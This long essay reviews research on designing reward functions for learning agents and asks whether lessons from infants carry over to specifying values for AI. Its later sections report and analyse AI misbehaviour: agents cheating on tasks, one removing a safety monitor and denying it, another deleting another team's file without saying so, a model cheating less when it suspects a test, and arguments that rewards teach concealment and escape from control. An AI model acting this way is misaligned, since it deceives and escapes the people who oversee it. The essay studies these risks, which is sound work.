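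The effect was largest in the third world. A simulated bird searched a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors for a worm that it couldn't see until it reached the same square. After the bird ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned its route using a model that treated the bird's current observation as a full description of the world, so the model kept predicting worms where the bird had found them before.

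Singh and colleagues gave it a weighted sum of two rewards:

reward = b₁ × (1 if it has just eaten) + b₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same square. Repeating a move it made one step ago adds nothing, and repeating one it last made ten steps ago adds 0.9 × b₂.

| Reward | b₁ | b₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
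| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A simulated bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward gave the bird about 0.89 for a move it had not made for ten steps, six times as much as it gave for eating. Someone who saw only these weights would probably conclude that the designer wanted the bird to explore and cared little about worms. The reward made up for a flaw in the bird's planning, so it could be a poor choice for a bird that planned well.

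*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) reports that evolved programs can also serve as reward functions, and that agents learned better with them than with the task's natural reward. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues (2020) adjusted the reward gradually instead of choosing one from a list. They repeatedly calculated how a small change in the reward would affect the agent's later success, then changed it in the direction that helped. In one of their worlds, one object was always bad, another was always fairly good, and a third was good in some lifetimes and bad in others. The learned reward encouraged agents to test the uncertain object early, then stay with the better of that object and the fairly good one.

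### Evaluators that evolve

In these experiments, a researcher or a program outside the world selected the reward. David Ackley and Michael Littman had tried something closer to natural selection in 1991. Their simulated creatures lived among plants, predators, walls and trees that offered shelter. Each creature had two small neural networks. One chose actions, and its connections changed with experience. The other was an innate evaluator that scored the creature's current situation, and its connections stayed the same for life. If the score rose after an action, the creature became more likely to repeat it. Offspring inherited both networks with mutations, but not what their parents had learned.

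Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest. Their report left out the learning rates and had no statistical tests, so in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran each type of population 4,000 times. They stopped each run after 2,000 steps if any creature was still alive.

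| Type of population | Average survival, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Adding evolution to learning increased survival by 61 steps. The difference is reliable but small, and 2,000 steps gives natural selection little time to improve an evaluator. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo gained more by replacing the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. Populations that used these rules survived for 1,277 steps on average with both learning and evolution. Those with learning but no evolution survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the neural-network populations that had both.

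Over much longer runs, Ackley and Littman saw the evaluator's role change. At first, natural selection preserved the genes that made the evaluator score plants as good, because creatures had to learn to approach them. Later creatures were born with a tendency to approach plants and no longer needed to learn it, so selection stopped preserving that part of the evaluator and mutations could accumulate there. Ackley and Littman called this effect shielding, in which good inborn behaviour can protect a bad evaluator from natural selection. An evaluator that once taught a population the right thing could therefore become wrong without visible harm until the creatures had to learn again.

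Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, found a more immediate failure. Their agents had to tell edible plants from poisonous ones and decide when to mate. The researchers rewarded each action by the energy it gained, which seems reasonable because agents died when their energy ran out. But each parent gave a third of its energy to its child, so agents learned not to mate. The population had nearly died out after 15,000 steps.

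A fixed positive reward for mating solved this problem and kept the population going. However, learning also kept poorly adapted agents alive, which hid their inherited faults from natural selection, much as shielding does. With evolution but no learning, the population did worse still, surviving for only about 1,000 steps. Since agents couldn't mate until they were 1,000 steps old, evolution had hardly any time to work.

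### Guidance that agents can't farm

A designer who wants to reward intermediate steps can avoid the problem of the stones by paying for changes in the agent's situation. The method is potential-based shaping, and the extra reward for each step is:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

This F is an extra reward, not the fitness function. The potential Φ (phi) is a number the designer gives to each state, higher for states that seem closer to success, and γ is the agent's discount factor.

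Let Φ be 2 when the agent holds a stone and 0 when it doesn't, with γ = 0.9. Picking up a stone gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, which is still more than a berry gives. Dropping it gives −2, discounted to 0.9 × −2 = −1.8 because it comes one step later, so the total reward for picking up a stone and dropping it is zero. Swapping one stone for another gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, so the short-sighted agent with a distant tree would go back to eating berries. Cracking a nut gives 10 − 2 = 8, because the stone is gone afterwards, so the agent still does it when nuts are within reach.

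The same cancellation happens over a whole lifetime. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, set out the calculation, in which the extra rewards add up as follows:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. The total therefore depends only on the agent's starting state s₀ and is the same whatever the agent does. Adding the same amount to every course of action can't change which is best.

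The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state alone and the formula uses the same γ as the agent. The designer also has to penalize falls in potential, not just reward rises, or the agent could go back and forth and collect only the rises. If a task ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(final state) is left over, and an agent might choose an ending because its potential is high. Designers usually prevent this by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

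Ackley and Littman's creatures also learned from changes in a score, which is close to potential-based shaping. But in the rebuilt version, only the direction of each change mattered. Three small improvements followed by one large setback gave three encouraging signals and one discouraging one, so the signals didn't cancel even if the setback wiped out the gains.

The guarantee also covers only the best possible behaviour, which a limited agent may never find. Shaping can still change what such an agent does, as it did for the short-sighted agent with the stones. For an agent that keeps learning, Wiewiora showed that shaping is equivalent to starting with different learned values, which experience eventually overwrites. Singh and colleagues argue that it therefore can't replace a lasting reward. The effect of a shaping bonus for opening boxes might wear off before any food appeared. Shaping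 also wouldn't help the bird in the corridors. Given the bird's faulty model, getting stuck was the best plan for a reward based on eating alone, and shaping leaves the best plan unchanged.

A bonus that changes the agent's goal can permanently correct for the agent's limits, but the agent may collect the bonus repeatedly instead of doing the intended task. A potential-based bonus, which leaves that goal unchanged, is much safer but can't repair a bad reward. Devidze calls this property invariance and says a designed reward should also be interpretable to people and informative enough to speed up learning.

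### Rewards that change during training

The agents described so far kept the same reward rule for life. Park and colleagues tried changing the rule partway through, to imitate toddlers, who they say explore freely before pursuing particular goals. Their agents first got a sparse reward, given only for reaching the goal. After about one, two or three twelfths of training, the agents also got a potential-based reward for moving closer to it.

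| Task | Sparse throughout | Dense throughout | Switch at 1/12 | Switch at 2/12 | Switch at 3/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7 | 63.4 | 168.9 |
| Reaching with a cart and pole | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 94.2 |

In each task, the best of the three switching times beat both fixed rewards. But the best time differed between tasks, and in the landing task the middle one did far worse than no switch. Picking the best of three times also tends to exaggerate the advantage. The order of the rewards still seems to matter, since agents that switched from dense to sparse rewards never matched the best result from switching sparse to dense, and with the robot arm they scored zero at every switching time.

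The comparison with toddlers is only an analogy, because Park and colleagues didn't study toddlers' rewards. Edward Tolman's experiments with rats are a closer precedent for their work. Rats that had explored a maze without food did better, once food was added, than rats that had found food there from the start.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated evolution to choose the timing of small built-in rewards. Agents in two grid worlds always received the task reward, plus small rewards for agency, novelty and reactivity. The agency reward was 1 whenever an action changed the agent's position, direction or what it was carrying. The novelty reward was 1/√N on the Nth visit to a state. The reactivity reward was higher the closer the agent was to the goal. All three were multiplied by 0.003, and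 their weights could change during training.

Four evolutionary algorithms each searched for the best schedule of weights. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba compared the results with the task reward alone and with three hand-written schedules. One hand-written schedule followed the order the paper finds in human development, from agency in newborns to novelty in infants and reactivity in adolescents. The scores below are averages over ten training runs, and the maximum is 1.

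| Reward | Key-and-door task | Three-room task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Best evolved schedule | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Worst evolved schedule | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Human order | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse order | 0 | 0.63 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |

The gains from the best evolved schedules are small compared with the variation between runs, and either gain could be due to chance. Every evolved schedule began with novelty as the largest of the three weights, so none followed the human order.

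But this is weak evidence against the human order, because all three hand-written schedules scored zero on the key-and-door task. The size or form of the extra rewards may have been the problem. The agency reward never runs out, and the reactivity reward is given for being near the goal, whereas a potential-based reward would be given only for getting closer. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops both. If the extra rewards came to 0.003 a step, an agent that put off finishing for 360 steps would collect 1.08, while it could never get more than 1 for finishing. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba doesn't test this explanation, but it would fit the finding that, in the three-room task, the evolved schedules that gave less weight to the extra rewards worked more reliably.

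### When the environment changes

A built-in reward works best when it captures something that stays the same across environments and leaves the rest to learning. In the world with boxes, food was always in a closed box, so a reward for opening boxes was useful in every lifetime. The boxes could be in any of six arrangements, and each agent learned the route for its own. But Singh and colleagues tested their rewards in the same six arrangements they had used to choose them. If closed boxes had later contained poison, the reward for opening them would have been harmful.

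In the three-room task, the search covered too little variety. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba selected each schedule using a single random seed, the number that fixes chance events in training. Two of the four evolved schedules then scored zero in seven of ten runs of the same task with different seeds. In terms of the optimal reward problem, the search had found a reward that suited one lifetime instead of the average over many.

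Park and colleagues tested larger changes. Agents that had switched from sparse to dense rewards did better than the others in a maze whose walls had unfamiliar textures. Another maze had three goals, one of them absent from training. Agents with the best switching times scored 82, 77 and 64 on the three goals, compared with 67, 69 and 58 for agents given dense rewards throughout. On the third goal, agents that switched at the latest time did no better than those given dense rewards throughout.

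When Zheng and colleagues changed what the agent's actions did, their learned reward still helped new agents, even ones with a different learning algorithm, whereas methods that passed on learned behaviour adapted poorly. If the "left" and "right" actions swap effects, a reward for reaching the correct object still applies, but a habit of choosing "left" now moves the agent the wrong way. This is good evidence that a reward can carry over to a new body or a new learner, provided that the same object is still the correct one.

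Apart from keeping a population alive, the rewards in these experiments steered agents towards things a program can easily count, such as meals eaten or goals reached, so researchers could compare thousands of reward functions by their results. The agent that kept moving boulders for another player after its caregiver left came closer to having a social value, but it learned that value from the caregiver's rewards during its own lifetime. The artificial fish that came to prefer their own group had no built-in reward for company.

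## Do the lessons from infants carry over to specifying values for AI?

Concern for other people is harder to measure than eating, but it is closer to what designers of powerful AI systems want. Many people develop this concern as they grow up. Turner and Pope argue that this makes humans the most useful evidence available about how a learner acquires good values.

### The argument from human beings

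People are general learners, and many of them come to care about others for their own sake. Turner and Pope think people's innate rewards are simple compared with what adults care about. If they are right, some process turns simple rewards and experience into concern for others, and an engineer might be able to use it in AI.

Turner contrasts this process with designs that exist only on paper. Theorists had discussed how to build an ideal machine that would fill the world with diamonds, and had suggested elaborate ways to make it care about real diamonds instead of its sensor readings. There may be no workable version of such a design. But some people already care about diamonds, so there must be an explanation of how they came to do so.

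Many researchers doubt that whatever makes people kind would still work in a far more capable system. Turner and Pope's side replies with the example of flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep a bird in the air also work for aircraft that carry much more. Until somebody understands how people come to care about each other, nobody can say how capable a system the same process would work in. That is a fair answer to confident pessimists, but not understanding the process is an equally poor reason for optimism.

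The research on infants supports only part of the argument, because it gives good evidence of innate rewards for sweetness and, in monkeys, for soft contact, but not for kindness. In the discussion under *alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, one commenter says that nobody proposes children or chimpanzees as supervisors for AI. The people we would trust with power are adults, who have been shaped by years of experience since infancy.

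In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes contrasts a person, who can learn to drive in about a week with little instruction, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and 5 billion dollars. Commenters replied that the learner driver already has years of experience of the world, and that engineers have spent a century fitting cars, roads and signs to human abilities. Kindness may depend on similar support from parents, neighbours and laws. If so, an engineer who copied only the innate rewards would be copying too little.

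### A penalty for getting caught

Byrnes's conclusion is more cautious than Turner and Pope's. He thinks social instincts show that some reward functions lead to compassion, at least sometimes, but he also thinks nobody knows how to write one for a machine. The reward function is a tiny part of a program but has a huge effect on its behaviour. A program that learns the board game Reversi will become an expert at losing if it gets +1 for losing and −1 for winning. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically spend only a few paragraphs on what to reward. Byrnes wants a research field devoted to the question, and he would find it useful even to have a proof that no suitable reward function exists.

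His main example is a penalty for lying. The program can apply the penalty only to lies that somebody detects, so in practice it penalises getting caught. For example, an agent might gain 1 from each lie, whether or not the lie succeeds, and lose 10 each time it is caught.

| Type of lie | Chance of getting caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50% | −4 |
| Careful | 5% | 0.5 |
| Very careful | 0.5% | 0.95 |

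The agent learns to avoid careless lies and to tell careful ones. Raising the penalty to 50 would reduce the net reward for a careful lie to −1.5, but a very careful lie would still earn 0.75.

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and says almost every reward in the technical literature is of this kind. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that such rewards will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. Each time it breaks a rule undetected and benefits, it learns that doing so is good.

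Parents can't punish lies they don't notice either, but many children grow up to be fairly honest. Byrnes proposes that this happens because people's innate rewards respond partly to their own thoughts. He imagines a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens and get his spouse a bubble tea, without anyone ever finding out. He wouldn't press it, because his sympathy reward extends even to creatures he has never met, and the thought of what he had done would hurt.

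The argument is convincing about small deceptions, but it is less certain that an agent that learns to hide mistakes in its work would also learn to want power, since people who are dishonest in small ways often don't commit serious crimes. Rewarding thoughts would also be difficult because someone would need to find the relevant ones inside the system. Byrnes warns in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that a brain-like AI might have millions of learned concepts that keep changing as it runs. An agent penalised for recognisable thoughts of deceit might also learn to think about deceit in a form that the detector misses, much as people avoid thinking about someone whose suffering upsets them.

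### Mapping the brain's own rewards

If the brain contains a reward function that can produce compassion, researchers could try to find it. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues this in the Asterisk essay that discusses Byrnes's theory. He divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two. Evolution may have produced training signals that nobody has thought of.

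Marblestone would map the circuits of the steering subsystem and compare related species with different social instincts. Researchers have already found some of these circuits in rodents. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase contact when the mouse rejoins others. Other researchers have found circuits involved in rats' response to tickling.

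These findings show that social drives can have identifiable mechanisms in the brain. But a mouse can seek company without caring how its companions feel, so finding a circuit for compassion would be a much larger achievement. Marblestone expects the work to take very large mapping projects and more than a few years. He also accepts that even a complete understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligent machine. His proposal is a good reason to fund the neuroscience, but delaying AI safety work until the results arrive would be risky.

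### Where people and AI systems differ

Natural selection tested innate rewards over an enormous number of lives, which no company can do with a powerful AI. In simulations of the optimal reward problem, the best rewards often lay in a narrow range, even when success meant only eating. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what an animal has learned is lost when it dies, so in most species only genes carry information to the next generation. The rewards that natural selection found must therefore fit into a genome, and a designer who could read them there, or in the brain, wouldn't have to repeat the search.

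That reply assumes that each reward would still work without the others. If hunger, fear, affection and pride lead to decent behaviour only because each limits the others, then copying a few of them could be worse than copying none. Natural selection also fitted these rewards to a particular kind of brain, while AI developers keep changing the learner. A good reward can depend closely on the agent that receives it, as with the simulated bird, whose reward for exploring made up for a flaw in its planning.

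Children are also weak. They depend on other people for many years and grow up among others of roughly their own ability. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that AI systems can solve expert-level problems but are not constrained by social norms and institutions. People's treatment of farm animals suggests how a much stronger group may treat a weaker one.

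People do sometimes care about those far less powerful than themselves, though. Some give up meat for the sake of animals, and parents look after infants who couldn't force them to. Marblestone mentions Geoffrey Hinton's hope that something like a maternal instinct could let people influence machines more capable than themselves, as a baby influences its mother. But parents and people who give up meat all depended on others as children, so their example doesn't show that such concern could develop in a mind that had never depended on anyone.

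Turner argues that the relevant question is how an individual's rewards lead to that individual's values. A common objection instead treats evolution as a designer that failed, because it selected people for reproductive success and they still invented contraception. Turner replies that this failure matters little, since nobody plans to build AI by repeating human evolution.

Turner is right that going from purpose to reward and going from reward to values are separate steps, but an AI designer has to complete both. The first step worked poorly in people, and their rewards also determine their values less closely than a designer would like. Byrnes notes that some people with an alcohol addiction take disulfiram, and some with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, to change what they find rewarding. We admire them for it, but an AI that edited its own reward to suit its current values would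 be hard to predict or correct.

Some people have little concern for others, although they have human genes and often had ordinary childhoods. Turner, Pope and those who agree with them consider this variation useful, because comparing people who care with people who don't may reveal which parts of the process matter. That is a sound research method, but the variation is much less reassuring when the goal is safety. If one person in a hundred were dangerously callous, the other ninety-nine could usually restrain them. But if one training run in a hundred produced a callous AI and a company ran a million copies of it, all the copies would be callous.

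An AI may gain options that no infant has, and this is the hardest difference to answer. An infant can't alter its own brainstem or copy itself. Byrnes points out that ordinary learning corrects a mistaken plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward function. Human values do sometimes hold up in unfamiliar situations, as with the button and the aliens, but that example is a thought experiment, and the most anyone gains in it is a drink.

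As a partial answer, a commenter on *Reward Function Design* suggests that an agent could treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, not as the valuable thing itself. An agent that knew this evidence might be wrong would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions. This would help only if the agent stayed uncertain, and nothing in the proposal ensures that.

The human case therefore suggests that reward and experience can produce a general learner that cares about others, and that it is worth studying how this happens. But it gives little reason to expect that a machine with a few infant-like rewards would also come to care about others.

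### Systems that learn from text first

Infants have rewards before they have many concepts, but today's commercial AI systems learn in the opposite order. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, then use rewards to adjust what it does. Commenters on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describe part of this second stage, in which another language model interprets a written set of principles and scores the first model's answers.

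A language model learns what people mean by words such as "friend" and "lie" before the rewards begin, so its developers can use those words to say what they want. This removes much of the difficulty that Turner raised about genes, which can't point to a concept the infant has yet to learn. But the model that gives the scores still judges only what it can see, so it can penalize only the lies it detects.

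Byrnes thinks that imitation of people, more than reward, explains why language models mostly follow instructions sensibly. For example, a model asked for a program without memory leaks usually won't delete all the code, even though an empty file has no leaks. A commenter gives reward more weight, arguing that training on text supplies many possible behaviours and rewards select among them. How far the evidence from infants applies depends on which of them is right. Byrnes says that his argument about getting caught would apply to language models whose abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on to train agents.

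*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the written principles of OpenAI, a leading developer, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment where instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

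Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that these values often conflict, and regrets that OpenAI treated a section on loving humanity as a matter of style and removed it. Under the new spec, the model should also avoid acting on its own theory of what someone really wants, and should support attempts to correct it or shut it down. For designers, people are proof that a learner can come to care about others, but not that it can also come to accept such correction, since hardly anyone grows up willing to be switched off.

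A written principle also has no effect until a model is trained to follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow its rulebook and is testing new training methods. It also mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Cheating has been measured better than isolated incidents have. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and one of the tracker's tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The figures for Claude and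 Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
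| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest. Training with rewards evidently doesn't have to produce frequent cheating, and developers' choices seem to make a large difference. The rates don't show which choices matter, because these models differ in their rewards, training tasks and much else.

A low rate could also mean that a model behaves well when it suspects a test. peralice (2026) tested this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

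This is the pattern we would expect if Byrnes's argument is right. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and used a single, rather obvious trap for this comparison. The extra sentence might also have worked as a reminder to behave well, like an honesty notice on an exam. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing the extra sentence with one that asks for honesty but doesn't mention a test.

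Models also hide what they have done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The testers at UK AISI hadn't prompted any of them to cheat, and they regard their counts as lower bounds because their automated monitor may have missed some cases. A model might deny cheating because it has learned to describe its work in the way graders prefer, rather than because it wants to avoid punishment, but the user is misled either way. More worryingly, InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

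### Five proposals for designing rewards

The brain uses many rewards, so a designer might use several instead of one. Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects the human brain to have hundreds or thousands of separate training signals. But adding rewards together produces another single reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for the user's approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 1.0. If the agent's reward is the sum of the two scores, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 1.5 to 1.4. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.6 to 0.5.

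The rewards also need to fail in different ways. If two rewards each miss one cheat in ten, only one in a hundred will get past both when the misses are unrelated, but the second reward adds nothing when both miss the same cheats. Byrnes sketches a pair that might complement each other, in which an AI rates each plan by its result and by whether people would remain in control throughout. A plan to take control and give it back later wouldn't satisfy the second rating. To show that several rewards work better than one, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with one reward or several, then compare them on loopholes that nobody knew about when choosing the rewards.

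Satiation is another feature of biological rewards that designers could copy. Food is less rewarding to someone who has just eaten, and Dulac's mice seek less company once they have had some. A racing boat might get 30 points for finishing and 10 for each lap of a loop of green blocks, so four laps would earn it more than finishing. If each lap instead gives half as many points as the one before, the loop can never give more than 20 in total, and finishing is worth more.

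An agent rewarded for meeting a need may learn to recreate it. An AI rewarded for relieving a user's distress, with less reward once the user is calm, could earn more by upsetting the user again. It might also try to secure its supply of reward far into the future, as people do when they stock up on food. Rigoli's rats kept pressing the lever when full until they had eaten in that state, so a reward that satiates doesn't immediately make an agent stop. A convincing test would give agents the means to create needs and to stockpile, and show that they did neither while still doing useful work.

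Timed rewards would imitate sensitive periods, or the way the brain can switch a signal off in some situations. Marblestone describes finches whose dopamine neurons respond to errors when the birds practise alone, but much less when they sing to a mate. A designer could similarly let an AI's values change only while trustworthy people were supervising it. This is one answer to Byrnes's worry about learning too much or too little from a flawed reward.

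The evidence on timing mostly discourages relying on any particular schedule of rewards. In Park and colleagues' simulations, the best moment to switch rewards differed from task to task, and some of Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's evolved schedules failed when only chance events changed. Early learning can also fix on the wrong thing, as when a chick that hatches beside a red box imprints on the box. Researchers would need to show that a schedule chosen on one set of tasks works on another, and that the values it produces survive a long period of unsupervised training full of loopholes better than those of an agent whose values kept changing.

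Keeping people in the feedback loop has the most obvious parallel in infancy, where caregivers' quick replies seem to shape babbling. But a caregiver knows far more than the infant and can usually tell whether it is babbling or choking. A person giving feedback to an AI that writes expert-level code very quickly may understand less than the AI does. The AI can also flatter people or, if it is powerful enough, threaten them. A commenter on *alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* has no better idea than human feedback but is still pessimistic about it for systems that greatly surpass people.

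To test this approach, researchers could plant errors and deceptions and measure how many the supervisors catch, with and without help from other AI systems. This would be a better test than whether users like the answers, because a flattering system is good at producing answers that users like. The researchers would then have to check that the agent behaved the same way on tasks it had good reason to think nobody would inspect.

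The remaining proposal is to test rewards by removing one signal and seeing what changes, following the logic of the leptin studies. Removing every signal would be uninformative because, as Byrnes says of the game-playing program MuZero, an agent whose reward is always zero will produce random outputs forever. Removing one reward before training shows whether the agent needs it to acquire a behaviour, while removing it after training shows whether the behaviour still depends on it. The two results can differ, as they might for a finch's song or a child's habit of saying thank you.

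If removing a signal changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because another signal may have taken over. In the leptin-deficient children, for example, some other signal reduced appetite during illness. Researchers could remove signals in pairs to find substitutes, but 20 rewards make 190 pairs, and each pair would need its own training run. They would therefore have to work mostly with small models and show that the results predict what happens in large ones. They should also state beforehand which behaviour they expect each removal to affect. A capable agent may also recognise the experiment, and removing a reward for accepting human control would be safe only if the agent had no way to act on what it learned.
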